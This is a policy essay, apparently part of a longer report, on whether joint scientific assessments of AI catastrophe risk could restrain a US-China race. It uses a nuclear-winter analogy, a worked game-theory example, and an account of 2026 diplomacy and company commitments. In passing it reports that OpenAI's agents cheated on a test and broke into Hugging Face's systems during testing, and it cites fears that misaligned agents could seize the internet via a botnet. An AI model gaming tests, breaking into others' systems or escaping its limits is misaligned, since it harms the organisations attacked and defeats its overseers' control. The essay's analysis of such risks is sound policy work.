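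Researchers could settle part of this dispute by giving the same agents the same goal, adding a legitimate way to reach it, and seeing whether they still cheat. It would support Tucker and colleagues' explanation if the cheating stopped, and the panel's if it continued. Researchers could also change the training and repeat the test. But they would need the original models and something close to OpenAI's test environment, so only OpenAI and the people it gives access to could do this properly. Tucker and colleagues think the company's liability is reason enough to act whichever explanation is right. That may be true for a court, but a foreign government would still need to know which explanation is right to judge whether its own laboratories face the same danger.

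A Chinese team could build its own version with an open model. If its agents also cheated, that would be stronger evidence of a general problem than committee reviews of OpenAI's disclosures, because the team would have used different training and made its own mistakes. If the agents didn't cheat, OpenAI could reasonably answer that the model was weaker or the test was different. Neither side would know which of the many differences mattered, whereas Aleksandrov's critics could point to a single wrong number.

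Better technical arrangements could provide some of the missing access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure evaluation infrastructure among the subjects that need research. In one possible arrangement, a company would keep its model's weights on a protected computer, where outside testers would run their own experiments and take away only the results. The testers could then check what the model did without relying on the company's account, and without the company handing over its most valuable property. Both would still have to trust whoever built the computer, and the testers would need some proof that the model on it was the one the company uses.

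## Whether a shared finding about AI danger could restrain rivals

Even if American and Chinese scientists could check each other's evidence freely and agreed that advanced AI had a serious chance of causing a catastrophe, their governments might both keep building it. A country that refrains from a nuclear strike avoids the smoke from that strike, but it may not avoid any of the danger from an AI system by declining to build it, because its rival can build one instead.

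In 2026, officials from both countries said publicly that AI posed risks they should manage together. The two governments opened talks and agreed to alert each other to serious incidents, but neither accepted a limit on how fast its companies develop AI.

### How the incentives differ

Sagan argued that smoke from a nuclear strike would harm the attacker even if nobody fired back. If he was right, striking makes a government worse off whether or not its rival has fired, so a leader who believes the science has a reason to hold back even without a treaty, inspectors or trust in the rival.

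Loss of control over an AI system is different because the harm could spread from wherever somebody builds the system. If China stopped building such systems and the United States did not, China would give up their benefits and still face much of the danger.

The two dangers also arise at different stages. The superpowers could own warheads for decades without producing any smoke, which is why Sagan could recommend keeping about a thousand for deterrence. An AI system can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. This makes it harder for a government to keep the advantage of having the system while giving up only the dangerous part.

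### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two countries each decide whether to race to build a much more powerful AI system. The first to build it gains 30, provided no catastrophe follows. If both race, each has an even chance of being first, so each can expect 15. If either country builds the system, there is a probability p of a catastrophe in which each country loses 100. If neither builds it, both stay at 0.

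If the rival holds back, a country that races can expect 30 × (1 − p) − 100 × p, which is above 0 only when p is below 30/130, or about 23%. If the rival races, the country faces the same risk of catastrophe whatever it does, and joining the race adds 15 × (1 − p), so joining is the better choice at any p below 1.

| Chance of catastrophe | Neither races | Only the rival races | Only this country races | Both race |
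|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −10 | 17 | 3.5 |
| 20% | 0 | −20 | 4 | −8 |
| 30% | 0 | −30 | −9 | −19.5 |

At 10%, each country does best by racing, and both end up better off than if neither had raced. At 20%, each still does best by racing, but both end up at −8 instead of the 0 they would get if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 30%, a country does best to hold back if its rival does, so mutual restraint is stable. But mutual racing is also stable, because a country that drops out alone goes from −19.5 to −30.

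A shared finding that p is above 23% would therefore make restraint possible but would not guarantee it. Each country would hold back only if it was confident enough that the other was doing the same. It would need to be about 82% sure if p were 25%, 54% sure if p were 30%, and 18% sure if p were 50%. A higher p can partly make up for poor verification, but if p were barely above 23%, each country would need to be nearly certain that its rival was holding back.

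This is why proposals for an AI agreement focus so heavily on verification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the number of calculations used to train a model and check compliance by tracking AI chips. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, argues that engineers should develop such methods now, and cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

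The threshold also depends on the stakes, since it equals the gain from winning divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from a catastrophe. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls to about 3%. If the gain is 100 instead of 30, it rises to 50%. Two governments could accept the same probability from a joint report and still make opposite choices, because one of them expected to gain much more from winning.

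### If racing adds to the danger

So far p has been the same however many countries race. That is probably too simple, because a developer in a hurry has less time to test its system and fix the problems it finds. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build ...".

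Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 25% when one country builds alone and 40% when both race. If one country races, its rival can expect −25 from staying out and −31 from joining, so it now does better to stay out. If one country holds back, its rival can expect −2.5 from racing alone, which is worse than the 0 it would get from holding back too. Restraint is then the best choice whatever the other country does. With a 25% risk from one builder, this holds whenever the risk from a race is above about 35%.

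The closest AI parallel to a self-defeating nuclear strike is a race that endangers everyone, including those who join it. Whether joining is self-defeating depends on how much a second racer adds to the danger, as well as on how large the danger is. A joint assessment might therefore do more good by estimating how much haste adds to the risk than by estimating the total risk. There is little evidence about the effect of haste. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that leaders at OpenAI had dismissed safety concerns raised inside the company, months before its models started breaking into other organizations' systems. That fits the view that companies take more risks in a race, but it is one episode at one company, and competition may not have been the reason.

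A risk that rises when both countries build doesn't always lead both to hold back. If the chance of catastrophe is only 10% with one builder but 30% in a race, a country that builds alone gets 17 and the other gets −10, while each gets −19.5 if they race. Each would like the other to stand aside, and might try to get so far ahead that the other gives up. Scientists could agree on all these figures and still be unable to tell the governments which of them should stop.

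The example also leaves out the fear of losing. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and Chinese officials may feel the same about the United States. Suppose coming second means a loss of 30. If the risk from one builder is 25%, staying out is then the better choice only if the risk from a race is above 47.5%, up from 35%. If the risk from a race is 40%, each country again needs proof that the other has stopped.

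A further problem is that China is behind. The law professor Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal to slow AI development if the deal keeps China in second place permanently. If China loses 10 from freezing the American lead, it gains by breaking the deal unless p is above about 31%, compared with 23% before. Salib proposes that the United States be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Such a threat could work only if Washington would withdraw it once China agreed. Restrictions that stay in place whatever China does may lower its chance of winning, but they give it no reason to accept a limit.

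### Objections to the comparison

Physical laws connect soot to sunlight and sunlight to temperature, so Western modelers could find and correct the mistake in the Soviet nuclear winter calculation. No equation connects a description of an AI system to the chance of losing control of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A Chinese scientist who doubted this could not check it by redoing a calculation, because it is a judgment about trends.

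But the physics never covered the amount of soot, the most uncertain part of nuclear winter. AI researchers also have evidence of a kind the climate scientists lacked, because AI agents have already escaped their limits on a small scale. The Hugging Face attack shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how likely a catastrophic one is. The decision in the worked example depends on that likelihood.

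Expert disagreement is a related difficulty. The American academy's committee agreed on a text even though its smoke estimates ranged very widely. AI experts disagree even about whether the worst outcome is plausible, and averaging their opinions would not settle much. If half of them put p at 5% and half at 50%, the average is above the 23% threshold, but a government that wants to race can cite the half who say 5%.

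Governments can agree on practical steps without agreeing on how likely the danger is. The American think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its AI talks with China to write joint guidelines for managing the risks of rapid gains in capability, and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. Someone who puts the danger at 5% could support both, since preparing to verify a limit does not commit anyone to adopting it.

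The profit motive is a harder objection to answer. Arms makers profited from building warheads, but nobody expected to profit from a nuclear war. AI companies expect enormous returns from the systems they call dangerous. Basu describes a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, in which the company set out a path to a value above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI said it would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", while reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

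Amodei replies that the market can reward caution. He says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This may well work for harms that would cost a company money, such as an attack on its customers. The argument is less convincing for a catastrophe, because the company would suffer only a small part of the harm. An international agreement could also leave existing products alone, as the 2025 proposal would. That would protect present revenue, but not the future profits or military advantages that investors and generals hope for.

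Finally, rivals can dismiss a warning as propaganda, as American analysts did with Soviet forecasts in 1984. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for slower AI development and urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips. China's commerce ministry called the essay more evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese policy commentator, complained that Amodei accepted the need for cooperation with China while trying to slow it down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

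Two days after the ministry's remarks, an opinion piece in the British magazine UnHerd made the opposite charge, under the title *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026). According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and other commentators were suspicious of the American government too, and said it had called for AI talks because it feared it was losing the race.

The Chinese critics had some grounds for suspicion, since tighter chip controls would help Anthropic against its Chinese competitors. But a warning can be true even if the company giving it stands to benefit. A rival has more reason to believe a warning that damages whoever gives it. In this respect, OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of its own agents is better evidence than a forecast attached to a request for export controls.

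### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In 2025 the American government was trying to shift attention away from the dangers of AI. At an AI summit in Paris that year, Vice President JD Vance "sought to refocus the AI conversation" from safety to opportunity, according to *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated the message in New Delhi in February 2026.

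The US approach to China changed in May, when President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing. The two agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), published by a think tank that supports Trump, quotes him as saying they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" and adds that these would cover biological, nuclear and cyber risks.

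In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump's administration. The meeting took place shortly before Xi visited Washington in late September. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) noted that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

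During the visit, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to a Chinese account described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). The governments then announced a channel for handling AI incidents and also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but CBS News found no major breakthroughs (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

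According to that article, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that nobody should have illusions about their differences.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (edited by Xiong, 2026), mentions no such agreement. It reports only that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human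 control, and that Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. The leaders may have agreed on more than the Chinese account mentions, but an agreement that only one side describes is hard to rely on.

Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Bessent told CNBC that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

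None of these steps would let either government know whether the other was holding back. The incident channel deals with a separate danger, that one side might mistake an AI accident for an attack. The promise about military decisions concerns how armed forces use AI and does not limit what companies build.

Sharing methods for testing models could make AI safer without an agreement to slow down. In the worked example, if better testing lowered p from 30% to 20%, each country's result from a race would improve from −19.5 to −8. But with p below 23%, each country would gain by racing even if the other held back. If testing lowered p to 10%, both countries would do better if they both raced than if neither did. Cooperating on safety is therefore worthwhile for rivals who refuse to slow down, but its success could weaken the case for slowing down.

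### What the companies said and did

In December 2025, Anthropic's position on China focused mainly on staying ahead. Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the US Senate, said that chips and chipmaking tools were the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The company had also stopped selling its models to firms with majority Chinese ownership.

By July 2026, many people in the AI industry wanted a way to slow down. That month, IFP reports, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In September, Amodei proposed that each company let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments try to coordinate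 with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its competitors. In terms of the worked example, this is the most useful part of the plan, because it produces evidence about whether a company is keeping its promises. A Chinese official would still have to trust the evaluators, and the one Amodei names, METR, is American.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. Basu reports that it includes "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it. Amodei called it "a start", and in November he proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems that build their successors. He still opposed a pause and wanted talks with China without loosening export controls.

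### What seems to have moved them

Amodei gives the clearest account of what changed someone's mind. He wants to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, and because of the attack on Hugging Face, for which he cites METR's investigation. Neither reason came from a joint assessment by scientists of rival states.

Events also seem to have mattered more in Washington. In early May the White House was considering a working group to oversee testing of powerful models before release. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, attributed this partly to a new Anthropic model, Mythos, which it called a "wakeup call" in *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026). The institute had long wanted such oversight, so its account of the government's motives is weak evidence. The White House accord followed a run of safety failures, which is better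 evidence, but the order of events doesn't prove that the failures led to the accord.

The UN panel's first report cannot have led to the two governments' dialogue, because Trump and Xi agreed to talk in May and the panel reported in July. The International AI Safety Report came out in February, early enough to have had some influence, but the American government had declined to support it. The Straits Times' account of Bessent's speech mentions no scientific report. Advisers may have used one in private, as Velikhov may have used the nuclear winter forecasts with Gorbachev. In both the Soviet record and the public record on AI so far, an actual accident seems to have impressed leaders more than forecasts of a worse one.
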